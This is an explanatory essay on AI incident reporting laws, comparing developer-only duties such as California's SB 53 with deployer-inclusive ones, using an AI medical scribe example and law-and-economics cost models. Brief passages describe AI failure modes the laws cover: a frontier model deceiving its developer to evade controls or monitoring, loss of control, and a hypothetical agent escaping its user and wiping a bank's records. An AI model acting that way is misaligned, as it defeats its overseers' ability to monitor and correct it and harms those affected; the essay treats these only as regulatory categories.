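# Developer-only and deployer-inclusive duties in AI incident reporting laws

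## Who builds, who uses and who sees an AI system fail

AI incident reporting laws require companies to tell a public authority when an AI system has caused serious harm or, in a few cases, has come dangerously close. The idea comes from industries such as airlines, hospitals, nuclear plants and drug makers, which have filed such reports for decades. The duty is new for AI. Wei and Heim (2025) found in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that, as of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted one for general-purpose systems, which can write, code or converse on almost any subject. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws.

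Every AI incident reporting law has to specify who must report. A developer-only law applies only to the organisations that train AI models or build AI systems. A deployer-inclusive law also applies to deployers, the organisations that use an AI system in their own work or offer it to the public. The choice matters because developers and deployers see different parts of a failure, and sometimes neither sees all of it.

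Where no law requires incident reporting, the public mostly hears of AI failures from journalists. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, gathered 9,001 incidents from three public databases and matched 1,901 of them to the US securities filings of the companies involved. The companies had reported 33 of those incidents themselves. That number is weak evidence on its own, because securities filings exist to inform investors, and one bad chatbot answer hardly affects the finances of a firm the size of Alphabet. But it suggests that disclosure rules written for another purpose will not adequately inform the public about AI failures.

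### One system and the parties along its supply chain

An AI scribe is software that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the note for the patient's record. One company may train a large language model and sell access to it. A software firm may then build the scribe on that model, adding speech recognition, instructions and letter templates. A hospital buys the scribe, its doctors use it, and a patient receives a letter it drafted.

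An AI system can fail without obvious signs. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, August 2026) describes a warning from Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog. One scribe dropped the first word of the test result "null demyelination", and the patient heard that they had demyelination, the nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis. Another swapped a prescribed drug for one with a similar name. A third wrongly recorded that a doctor had advised a patient to stay on Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor mentioned. The NHS in England uses 27 AI scribes.

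Real supply chains have many more links than this. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) use more than 13,000 public documents to map about 9,700 organisations. They count chip makers, cloud companies and the people who label training data as upstream parties, meaning those who supply something others need for their AI work. They describe the supply chain as a network because the same firm can supply one partner and depend on another.

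In the scribe's case, the model company and the software firm are both developers, and the hospital is the deployer. Under the EU AI Act, a "provider" is whoever develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The software firm is therefore the provider of the scribe, and the model company is the provider of the model only. As Allmendinger and colleagues apply the Act's definitions, the maker of a model inside another firm's system is not that system's provider. The Act gives no role to the patient or to a person who uses an AI system privately.

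Of these words, "operator" varies the most in meaning, depending on the law or author using it. In the US crash reporting order for automated vehicles, it means a company that runs vehicles with automated driving, so an operator is a kind of deployer. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) applies the word to firms further downstream that add their own processing to a service a deployer has put together.

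One firm can hold two of these roles. Cen and colleagues give the example of OpenAI, which runs a research lab, supplies models to other companies and deploys its own chatbot. Meta was both provider and deployer of the support assistant that hackers exploited in April 2026 to reset Instagram passwords. (The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of such events, lists the hackers as deployers too, which shows how loosely people use the term.) A hospital whose own engineers built its scribe would also be both provider and deployer.

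A developer-only law reaches nearly everyone who could know about a failure when the developer also deploys the system, but only some of them when another firm deploys it. Wei and Heim observed in 2025 that most model developers also served users directly, but they expected more firms to operate between developers and users, each drawing on several developers' models. If they are right, developer-only laws will miss more of those who could know about a failure over time.

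### What a report is for

One purpose of incident reporting is learning, and the model people usually cite is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports from American aviation since 1975. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs the system and removes names from the reports. The aviation regulator can use them for enforcement only in exceptional cases. Wei and Heim credit these protections for much of the system's success, but they also note that a railway scheme modelled on it attracted only 23 of about 800 companies.

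When the aim is accountability, the authority wants to know whom to investigate. Firms may also be more careful if they know they would have to report an incident. One study that Wei and Heim cite found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut consumer complaints of identity theft by about 10%.

Incident reports can also support emergency response. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center, for example, is a single point of contact that takes calls about pollution and railway accidents and passes them to whichever agency can act. A first report for this purpose can lack detail as long as it arrives quickly.

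Wei and Heim found few systems that pursue both learning and accountability, because people who fear a fine do not report their mistakes voluntarily. The best reporter also depends on the aim. In an emergency, the authority needs to hear from whoever is at the scene, but to learn from an incident it needs someone who can explain the fault. In either case, the party best able to report may also have the most to lose in court.

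### Detection, attribution, notification

Before any authority receives a useful report, someone has to get through three steps.

Detection means noticing that a harmful or dangerous event has happened. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) also includes sorting real incidents from false alarms. Automated monitors do much of this work, but they miss a lot. In one study of generative AI cloud services that the paper cites, humans reported 38.3% of the incidents. Those incidents were faults in running cloud services, which are presumably the kind monitors catch best, whereas a missing "null" sets off no alarm.

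Attribution means establishing that an AI system contributed to the event, and which one. If the hospital learns that the letter was wrong, the language model may have dropped the word, the software firm's template may have cut it, or a doctor may have edited the draft. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* describes a harder case, in which the fault comes from how components interact and appears only in use. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, want every report to name the exact model and system version, so that investigators can group incidents from the same system. They also ask for run-time settings such as "temperature", which controls how random the model's choice of words is. A ward sister is unlikely to have any of this information.

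Notification means telling the authority, or telling another party who must then tell it. Detection does not always lead to notification. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) lists a case in which OpenAI's internal systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting, but the company allegedly did not alert the authorities.

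### What the developer sees

A developer that runs its model on its own servers can monitor the model's inputs and outputs. In the usual setup that Sidhu and colleagues describe, fast filters check both, slower classifiers re-examine anything suspicious, and further monitors search the accumulated logs for problems the filters missed.

This gives the developer a view across customers that no single customer has. Anthropic detected and disrupted a campaign in which a Chinese-linked group used its coding tool, Claude Code, for espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, some 500,000 people, exhibit risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, whereas a psychiatrist would meet those users one at a time. Developers can also see patterns in routine faults. If an AI scribe gets a certain phrase wrong,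 each hospital has one odd letter, while the software firm may have complaints from thirty hospitals and so have reason to look for a common cause.

Gomez and colleagues argue that, for most kinds of AI incident, the early signs of danger are visible almost only to developers, who have the least incentive to report them. They call this "detection asymmetry". A developer can see its model help someone towards a weapon but cannot see whether anyone came to harm, because the harm happens outside its systems, and the people who could judge the harm never saw the conversation.

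This is a strong argument for putting a duty on developers, but it goes too far as a general claim about who sees failures. It rests on applying a framework to ten incidents, chosen mainly to cover weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, where misuse leaves traces in the logs. The scribe's error leaves no such trace, so to the model company the faulty note looks like thousands of good ones.

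Several things further limit what the developer can see. Some business customers buy access under contracts that bar the developer from retaining their data, and hospitals have good reason to want such terms. Others run the model on their own machines, which they can do when the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the developer then receives no logs. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, requested by the state's governor, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) concede that developers of open models may be ill-equipped to track their models' impact, and suggest monitoring the companies that host the models instead. Even where logs exist, keeping them raises privacy problems, since attackers can sometimes identify people from supposedly anonymous data. Firms along the chain also keep what they know about risks to themselves.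 *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* attributes this mostly to commercial confidentiality.

### What the deployer sees

Unlike the model company, the hospital holds the original test result, knows what the doctor meant to say, and can find the patient. It may also have its own records. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems (those in uses the Act lists as dangerous to health, safety or rights) to monitor them in use and keep the automatic logs they control.

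A deployer may hold evidence of an AI failure that nobody checks. Brady (2026), in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts*, warns that AI scribes' mistakes are hard to detect. Stanciuc explains that faulty notes are fluent and plausible, so busy clinicians miss the errors when they glance over the notes before signing. Healthwatch England found that it is often patients who notice the mistakes.

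Deployers still have one advantage in learning of failures, because people tend to complain to whoever served them. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency 10%. Patients are not in the same position as shoppers, but a patient who receives a frightening letter will probably also ring the hospital, and may never learn which company trained the model. Some reporting channels already build on this. In August 2026 ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, opened its reporting network to AI errors submitted by hospitals and clinicians, as Taylor (2026) reported in *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*.

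A deployer is poorly placed to identify the cause of a failure because it sees only one site and cannot inspect the model. Allmendinger and colleagues note that a provider can change an AI system's behaviour without notifying the deployer, so a hospital may not know that its AI scribe has changed since last month.

### Who must report, and what they must report

People arguing about these laws often conflate who must report with which events trigger the duty. Bommasani and colleagues treat these as separate choices, along with what a report must contain and who receives it. Wei and Heim also separate them.

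Changing only who must report, or only what must be reported, would not get the scribe's error reported. Suppose California, in response to a case like the demyelination letter, extended SB 53 to hospitals. The hospital still would not have to report the letter, because SB 53 covers a short list of extreme events and a wrong letter is not among them. Now suppose the state instead made every AI error in a medical record reportable but left the duty on model developers alone. The developer would have to report errors it has no means of discovering.

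Who must report and what they must report are separate choices, but they have to fit each other. Bommasani and colleagues note that those who report must have the means to monitor for the reportable event. Gomez and colleagues complain that under both SB 53 and the EU Act, the duty in most cases begins only once harm has occurred. Their complaint seems to be only about what is reportable, but a law that requires confirmed harm also depends on someone who can confirm it, and in a hospital that is seldom the company that trained the model.

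The main laws place the duty on these parties:

| Law | Who must report or give notice | Design |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful ("frontier") models | Developer-only |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Developer-only |
| Illinois's frontier AI law | Developers of frontier models | Developer-only |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers, and deployers, who must inform the provider first | Deployer-inclusive |
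| US crash reporting order for automated vehicles | Manufacturers and operators | Deployer-inclusive |
| Colorado's AI law | Developers and deployers | Deployer-inclusive |

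## The least-cost detector: the principle and a worked example

One way to choose among these designs is to put the duty on the least-cost detector, the party that can learn of an incident, and recognise it as one, at the lowest cost. The law has no settled doctrine by that name. The phrase adapts older ideas from law and economics, which studies how legal rules change people's incentives. Those ideas come from work on accidents, fraud and pollution, so they fit AI reporting loosely in places.

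### Where the principle comes from

The oldest of these ideas is the "cheapest cost avoider", from Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Coleman, in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, calls it the most important book in fifty years on the theory of tort, the law that decides who pays when one person injures another. Suppose sparks from a railway burn $10,000 worth of a farmer's hay. The railway could prevent the fire by fitting a $1,000 guard on the engine's chimney, or the farmer could prevent it by leaving a strip of land bare, for $3,000. If the railway has to pay for burnt hay, it will fit the guard. If the farmer bears the loss, the farmer will clear the strip, and preventing the fire will cost $2,000 more than necessary unless the two strike a deal. On Calabresi's approach, the railway should pay because it can prevent the fire for less. Calabresi also counted the cost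 of administering the rules, so the comparison should include the cost of a reporting law's paperwork.

A hospital that did not build the model inside its AI scribe might object to a duty that arises from someone else's fault. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, examined when the law should penalise people who are not the main wrongdoers or beneficiaries but might be able to prevent the misconduct. Accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud are the usual examples. Kraakman's "gatekeepers" can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate, as when an accountant refuses to sign false accounts. Reporting an AI incident is a weaker intervention, because the firm tells the authority after the event and may go on using the system.

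The third idea is self-reporting, which Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added to a standard model in which an authority catches only some offenders. If a polluter has a 10% chance of paying a $100,000 fine, the expected fine is $10,000. If the authority charges anyone who confesses slightly less than $10,000, polluters will confess. They will be deterred about as much as before, and the authority will no longer have to spend money finding them. Unlike the polluters in this model, who know what they have done, a company often does not know that its AI system has failed.

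Published work on AI comes close to stating the least-cost detector principle. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes a growing consensus among scholars, with a range of caveats, that AI developers are the least-cost avoiders. But the paper is discussing who should pay for harm, and it does not try to settle the debate. The closest argument about reporting is the "detection asymmetry" of Gomez and colleagues, which is based on who holds the data. They use it to argue that reporting should be mandatory, but they do not compare what detection would cost developers and deployers.

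### The argument and its weak points

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Reports of AI incidents have social value.
2. Developers and deployers face different costs of detecting an incident.
3. A legal duty leads firms to detect and report incidents that they would otherwise have missed or kept quiet.
4. So the duty belongs on whichever party can detect incidents most cheaply.

An incident report has social value, but little of it goes to the firm that files the report. A software firm that learns its scribe drops the word "null" can fix the fault quietly, although rival firms may have the same fault and their patients would gain from hearing about it. A reporting duty can also make firms more careful, but how much depends on whether the reports arrive. In the formal model of *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), the extra effort that a vendor puts into reducing harm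 is proportional to the probability that a reportable incident reaches the regulator in a form it can act on. A duty with a narrow scope, or one that firms mostly ignore, therefore adds little effort.

The costs are harder to estimate. Bommasani and colleagues argue that incident reporting is cheap compared with other AI regulation, since a firm bears a reporting cost only when something goes wrong. That is true of filling in the form, but a firm also has to look for incidents, and it pays for looking even in years when nothing happens. How much it pays depends on what it already does. A developer that runs automated monitors for its own purposes can add one more check for very little, whereas a hospital would have to take clinicians off other work to reread notes. But if a patient calls to complain, the hospital learns of the error at almost no cost. The cheapest detector probably changes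 from one kind of incident to the next, which is a difficulty for a law that has to name one party in advance.

Legal duties produce reports. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that device manufacturers, who are legally required to report, submit 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the US drug regulator's central database. Firms also tend to read their duties narrowly. Some US states exempted encrypted data from their breach notification laws, and companies then failed to report breaches in which the thief also took the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

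Even a duty that has all the effects its supporters hope for should not necessarily fall on one party alone. The railway's and the farmer's precautions were substitutes, since the bare strip adds nothing once the guard is on the chimney. Efforts to detect incidents are rarely substitutes, because each party notices incidents that the other misses. In an emergency-room study that Wei and Heim cite, healthcare staff identified the most new incidents, but patients, their families and the hospital's risk managers also found some. This seems to be the most serious objection to the principle, though it is weaker the more the parties' knowledge overlaps.

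### Finding an incident and explaining it

The party that can detect an incident at the lowest cost may be unable to say what caused it. If the law requires a full account of the cause, a hospital that detects incidents cheaply would face high reporting costs, since it would have to investigate a model it cannot inspect. One solution is to require less information at first. Wei and Heim suggest that a phased duty may suit severe incidents, with a short notice soon after discovery and amendments as the investigation continues. The hospital could then send the notice and leave the explanation to the developer. To lower the cost of identifying the cause, *The Law of Stop* proposes giving deployers access to the provider's documented testing and validation procedures, with safeguards for confidential material.

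The least-cost detector may also have the most to lose from documenting an incident. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) reviews eight years of work on the AI Incident Database, which McGregor founded in the hope that companies would share their own incidents, though most have not. McGregor explains that a careful written account of what went wrong is useful to a plaintiff's lawyer, so the companies that understand AI failures best are also the most reluctant to document them. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about two thousand similar lawsuits waiting on the result. Hospitals similarly worry that written accounts of their errors will be used in malpractice claims.

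The lower penalty that Kaplow and Shavell propose for those who come forward helps only in part, because a regulator can reduce its own fine but not the damages that a patient wins in court. To protect reporters from lawsuits, a legislature would have to keep their reports out of evidence. This might encourage reporting. In one survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law shielded the reports from legal discovery, the process by which each side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents. But shielding reports would also deprive injured patients of evidence.

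### The incentive not to look

If a firm must report only the incidents it knows about, it can avoid the duty by not looking for them. For example, a hospital that audits its AI scribe's notes will find errors that it must then report, but it can avoid this without breaking any rule by never auditing them. A badly drafted duty could therefore leave the authority knowing less than it would with no duty.

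There is little direct evidence of this in AI. Wei and Heim cite work suggesting that firms may deliberately keep less documentation when they fear incident reports will appear in later litigation. McGregor reports that many companies collect "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, without describing them as harms or incidents. This practice is milder than refusing to look for problems, and it may make products safer, but a duty that applies only to "incidents" might not cover these records.

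Banking law has dealt with a similar problem. Banks in the United States must report suspicious transactions to the government. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) describes how a bank risks a fine if it fails to report a transaction that prosecutors later treat as money laundering. Formally, the fine is for lacking proper detection and reporting procedures, but regulators judge those procedures by whether the bank caught what it should have, so a bank cannot defend itself by saying it did not know about the laundering. In the paper's formal model, though, a bank facing low fines still stops monitoring, because paying the occasional fine is cheaper than checking every transaction.

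Some invented figures show how large the fine has to be. A hospital would find one reportable incident a year if it looked. Looking costs $2,000 and reporting the incident adds $5,000 in expected legal costs, for a total of $7,000. If the authority has a 10% chance of learning of an unreported incident from someone else, the hospital will look only if the fine exceeds $70,000. If the chance is 30%, the fine has to exceed only about $23,000.

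A second reporter can provide that higher chance. If developers and deployers must both report, and one stays silent, the other's report may expose it. The search for a single least-cost detector leaves out this argument for overlapping duties, which holds even when the second party finds few new incidents.

### A thousand incidents

The figures in the following example are also invented. AI systems cause 1,000 reportable incidents in a year. Developers detect 30% of them and deployers detect 60%. Detection is independent, meaning that deployers are equally likely to notice an incident whether or not the developer has noticed it. Firms report everything they detect if the law requires it, and otherwise report nothing.

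If *d* is the share that developers detect and *p* the share that deployers detect, the share that at least one of them detects is

1 − (1 − *d*)(1 − *p*).

Each bracket is the share of incidents that one party misses, and the product of the two is the share that both miss. Here the product is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, so the two parties together find 72% of the incidents.

Suppose that deployers tell only the developer, and that developers pass on 80% of what they hear. This represents a weak version of the EU's relay from deployer to provider. Developers detect 300 incidents themselves. Deployers tell them about another 420, and the developers pass on 336 of those.

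| Who must report | Incidents that reach the authority |
|---|---|
| Developers only | 300 |
| Deployers only | 600 |
| Both, directly to the authority | 720 |
| Developers, with deployers informing them | 636 |

The relay loses 84 incidents. *The Law of Stop* proposes that serious incidents go to the authority and the provider at the same time, which would recover all 84 and still give the developer the information it needs to fix the fault.

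Deployers report more incidents in this example, but at a much higher cost per report. Suppose 20 developers each spend $100,000 a year to comply, and 20,000 deployers each spend $2,000. The developers' 300 reports cost $2 million, or about $6,700 each. The deployers' 600 reports cost $40 million, or about $67,000 each. Developers are therefore the least-cost detectors, though they miss 70% of the incidents.

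If the law already binds developers, the case for binding deployers too depends on the cost of each additional incident reported. Binding every deployer costs $40 million and gets 420 more incidents reported, at about $95,000 each. That may be worth spending if a typical report prevents a death, but probably not if it prevents something as minor as a spelling mistake in a letter.

A legislature can bind only some deployers. Suppose that 2,000 of them use AI in high-risk settings, such as hospitals, and would detect 60% of the 420 extra incidents. Binding only those deployers would cost $4 million and bring in reports of 252 more incidents, at about $16,000 each. Extending the duty to the remaining 18,000 would cost another $36 million and bring in 168 more, at about $214,000 each. This difference matters more to the choice of whom to bind than the $95,000 average across all deployers. Real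 costs will differ from these and will vary between, for example, a large hospital and a small clinic.

Even when both parties report directly, 280 incidents go unreported because neither party has noticed them. Sidhu and colleagues point out that providers and deployers may both be unable to detect some incidents, especially those whose effects are spread thinly over many people, so only the people affected can report them. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. A voluntary channel for patients would cost deployers nothing, although the authority would have to pay someone to read the reports.

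### When both parties see the same incidents

The total of 720 assumes independence, and there is little reason to expect that to hold exactly. Everyone is likely to notice an obvious failure, but they may all miss a subtle one.

Suppose that half of the 1,000 incidents are obvious and half are subtle. Developers detect 50% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, and deployers detect 90% and 30%. The averages are still 30% and 60%. Applying the formula to each half gives 475 obvious incidents and 185 subtle ones, or 660 in all. Deployers now add only 360 incidents to what developers report, and if the law binds all 20,000 deployers, each extra incident costs about $111,000.

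Suppose instead that half the incidents are cases of misuse, which developers are better placed to notice, and half are factual errors, which deployers are better placed to notice. Developers detect 50% of the misuse and 10% of the errors, while deployers detect 30% and 90%. Overall, developers again detect 30% of incidents and deployers 60%, but together they find 325 cases of misuse and 455 errors, or 780 incidents in total. Each incident that deployers add to the total costs about $83,000.

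With the same averages, the total could be as low as 600, if deployers noticed everything that developers noticed, or as high as 900, if the two never noticed the same incident. The cost per extra incident would be about $133,000 in the first case and $67,000 in the second. Nobody appears to have measured this overlap for AI. The division between misuse and factual errors seems closer to how AI fails, given what each party can observe, but some errors are subtle enough to escape both, so real incidents probably follow a mix of the two patterns.

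The parties can also affect each other's ability to detect incidents. *Multiple Gatekeepers* extends gatekeeper theory to business deals with several gatekeepers, where one's ability to deter fraud may depend on what the others do, and suggests reforms to compel them to cooperate. In AI, one hospital's complaint might lead the software firm to search its records and find the same fault at thirty other hospitals. Neither would have found those cases alone, and the simple formula does not count them.

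Duplicate reports also have some value. In the independent version of the example, both parties notice 180 of the incidents. Wei and Heim describe a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife in which staff of the US air traffic organisation supplied 7% of the reports in the aviation regulator's database and added information to another 7% that others had already reported. A second report could be more useful for AI, because the hospital knows what happened to the patient and the developer knows which version of the model was running.

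### Crying wolf

The discussion so far has assumed that every report describes a real incident. But firms that fear a penalty for not reporting will also report events that turn out not to be incidents, and an authority with limited staff may then find it harder to pick out the serious cases. Takáts models this problem using banks and money laundering.

In the model, a transaction is either legal or money laundering. The bank can pay to monitor it, which gives the bank an imperfect signal of which kind it is. The bank then decides whether to file a report. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, not the signal, and uses this to decide how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it proves money laundering in a transaction that the bank did not report, but it does not penalize false alarms.

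Suppose that 10% of transactions are money laundering and that the signal is right 90% of the time. If the bank reports only when the signal is suspicious, a reported transaction has a 50% chance of being money laundering and an unreported one has a chance of about 1%, so the government learns a great deal from a report. If the bank reports everything, each reported transaction has a 10% chance of being money laundering, which the government already knew.

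The size of the fine determines which of these happens. When fines are very low, the bank does not monitor. Within a middle range, it monitors and reports only suspicious transactions. Above that range, it reports everything, because a needless report costs little and a missed one could be ruinous. The government then catches no more money launderers than it would if banks had never monitored, and society has still paid for the monitoring and the paperwork.

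Takáts's remedies include lower fines, a period free of fines for banks with a good reporting record, and a fee for every report. Takáts also finds that fines should fall as the crime becomes more harmful, because the government investigates worse crimes harder and a bank is already more likely to be fined for missing one. A legislator writing a law about catastrophic AI risk would probably be inclined to raise fines as the potential harm grows.

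The evidence for the model is suggestive at best. In the United States, the yearly number of suspicious activity reports from deposit-taking institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, but prosecutors may have had other priorities after the attacks of September 2001. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) used better data, from Italy, to compare banks before and after inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, and the increase was not confined to low-quality reports. That counts against the simplest version of the worry, although the study measured the effect of inspections, not of larger fines.

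AI reports may also lose less of their value than bank reports do in the model. Takáts assumes that banks cannot convey in a report how strongly they suspect a transaction. An AI incident report can include how badly someone was hurt and which system was involved, and the authority can sort reports by those details. The transactions in the model are also unrelated, whereas many AI incidents come from the same system, so later reports can make earlier ones more informative. For this reason, Gomez and colleagues want authorities to assess incidents with a shared root cause together, as EU rules already require financial firms to do with related computer failures.

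Reports also have to be triaged, or sorted. Sidhu and colleagues warn that large volumes of alerts create a lot of work for the people who check them, and that AI has no standard system for classifying incidents by severity. Other industries divide the work across levels. In nuclear power, national systems collect the reports and pass only those with wider lessons to the international system.

How good the sorting must be depends on how many false alarms arrive. In the example of 1,000 invented incidents with independent detection, binding both parties might bring in 2,280 false alarms along with the 720 real incidents. If the authority has time to investigate 500 reports and picks them at random, it will reach about 120 real incidents. Under a developer-only law with no false alarms, it would have reached 300. If a quick first check keeps 90% of the real incidents and 10% of the false alarms,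 investigating 500 of the remaining reports at random will reach about 370 real incidents, so the broader duty does better than the developer-only law. If the check keeps 30% of the false alarms instead, the authority will reach only about 243, fewer than under the developer-only law.

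## California's SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois: duties on developers alone

California's frontier AI law is unlikely to produce too many reports, because it binds very few companies and requires them to report very few events. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a page in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the full text.

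### Which developers must report

SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, which are foundation models trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Performing 10^26 operations would take nearly four months on 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second. The total includes both the original training run and later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model), so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

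A company becomes a frontier developer once it starts such a training run, even if it has no product yet. But the company itself must have used, or intend to use, that much computing power. A software firm that builds an AI scribe on someone else's frontier model, perhaps with a little fine-tuning, seems to fall outside the definition. SB 53 therefore leaves out many developers, as well as every company that only deploys models.

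SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, whatever its revenue. The law's revenue threshold, $500 million a year, applies to other duties, but summaries often describe SB 53 as a law for companies above that threshold. For example, *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*, a guide from the law firm Fisher Phillips, presents it as focused narrowly on these "large frontier developers".

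| Provision of SB 53 | Applies to |
|---|---|
| Report critical safety incidents | Every frontier developer |
| Publish a basic transparency report with each new frontier model | Every frontier developer |
| Do not retaliate against safety staff who disclose serious dangers | Every frontier developer |
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | Large frontier developers |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments for models in internal use | Large frontier developers |
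| Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | Large frontier developers |

The common description is more accurate about enforcement. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and the maximum of $1 million is less than 0.2% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue. If the Attorney General had a 10% chance of learning of an unreported incident, the expected penalty would be at most $100,000, which may be less than the lawsuits that a report would bring would cost the company. But companies also care about their reputation, and a protected employee might raise the chance of exposure well above 10%. A frontier developer with lower revenue has the same duty to report, but SB 53 sets no penalty for breaking it.

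### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

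A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

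A single injury makes an incident reportable if it results from stolen weights or loss of control. Property damage counts only above $1 billion, so if an AI agent escaped its user's control and wiped a small bank's records, the incident would probably not be reportable if nobody was hurt. The deception category covers only deception of the developer, so it would not apply if a model misled a hospital to get around the hospital's own checks.

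Developers are better placed to notice some of these events than others:

| Event | What the developer may see for itself | What it may have to learn from others |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen or altered weights, with injury | The theft | The injury, and its link to the stolen model |
| Catastrophic harm | What its model did, if it has the logs | That those outputs or actions led to the harm |
| Loss of control, with injury | Unusual commands, if it has the logs | The injury, and that the user had lost control |
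| Deception of the developer | The deception, if its monitors catch it | Little or nothing |

### Reporting to the Office of Emergency Services

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. An amendment in July 2025 added the 24-hour deadline. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for legislators that month by staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, gives the example of a developer that detects its model has helped someone make a biological weapon. The staff reasoned that the police could respond faster than the Attorney General, who was due to receive the reports at the time.

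The report is short and gives the date, a plain description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Business groups objected that a developer may not know all the facts within 15 days. SB 53 partly meets this objection by letting developers amend their reports later. It does not require amendments, so its approach is a looser version of the phased reporting that Wei and Heim suggest.

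The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so journalists cannot obtain them by request. But SB 53 does not bar their use as evidence in lawsuits, so developers still have the reason for silence that McGregor describes.

Both deadlines start when a developer discovers an incident, but the reporting section does not require developers to look for incidents. Another section partly fills this gap for large frontier developers, whose published safety frameworks must describe how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. A large developer that departs from its framework, for example by no longer monitoring its logs as promised, breaks the law and risks the penalty. Smaller frontier developers do not have to make such promises.

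### Deployers, the public and weaker models

SB 53 gives deployers no role. It uses "deploy" to mean a developer making a frontier model available to others, so a hospital that uses an AI scribe has not deployed anything in this sense.

Members of the public, presumably including hospitals, may report critical safety incidents through the same channel as developers. Under the codified text that Counsel Stack reproduces, however, the Office of Emergency Services "shall" review developers' reports but "may" review the public's. From 2027, the office must also publish a yearly summary covering only the incidents it has reviewed. If staff don't review a hospital's report, the summary will omit the incident unless a developer also reports it.

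This discretion makes sense for an office with limited staff, since a channel open to 39 million Californians may attract many false alarms. But sorting reports by sender is crude, because a report from a chemical plant with sensor records and an injured worker has no better claim to the office's attention than a complaint from someone annoyed by a chatbot's answer.

SB 53 encourages, but does not require, frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving their models below the 10^26 threshold. This encouragement does not extend to developers that make only models below the threshold.

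A deployer can also contact the developer directly. Every frontier developer must publish, with each new frontier model, a way for people to contact it. If a message alerts the developer to a critical safety incident, that presumably counts as discovering the incident and starts the 15 days. But SB 53 does not require the deployer to send such a message or the developer to read it.

### Why the mandate stopped at developers

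Before SB 53, California's legislature passed another bill to regulate frontier models, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill would have bound more kinds of company. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists developers, the companies that provide their computing power, and auditors. The bill did not extend to developers' customers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting among other things that it did not consider whether an AI system "is deployed in high-risk environments". Taken literally, this objection might have led the legislature to write its next bill around deployers in hospitals or power grids.

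Newsom instead asked a group of experts for advice, and Bommasani and colleagues delivered their report in June 2025. They favoured a hybrid of mandatory and voluntary reporting, such as requiring reports from model developers and inviting voluntary ones from downstream users.

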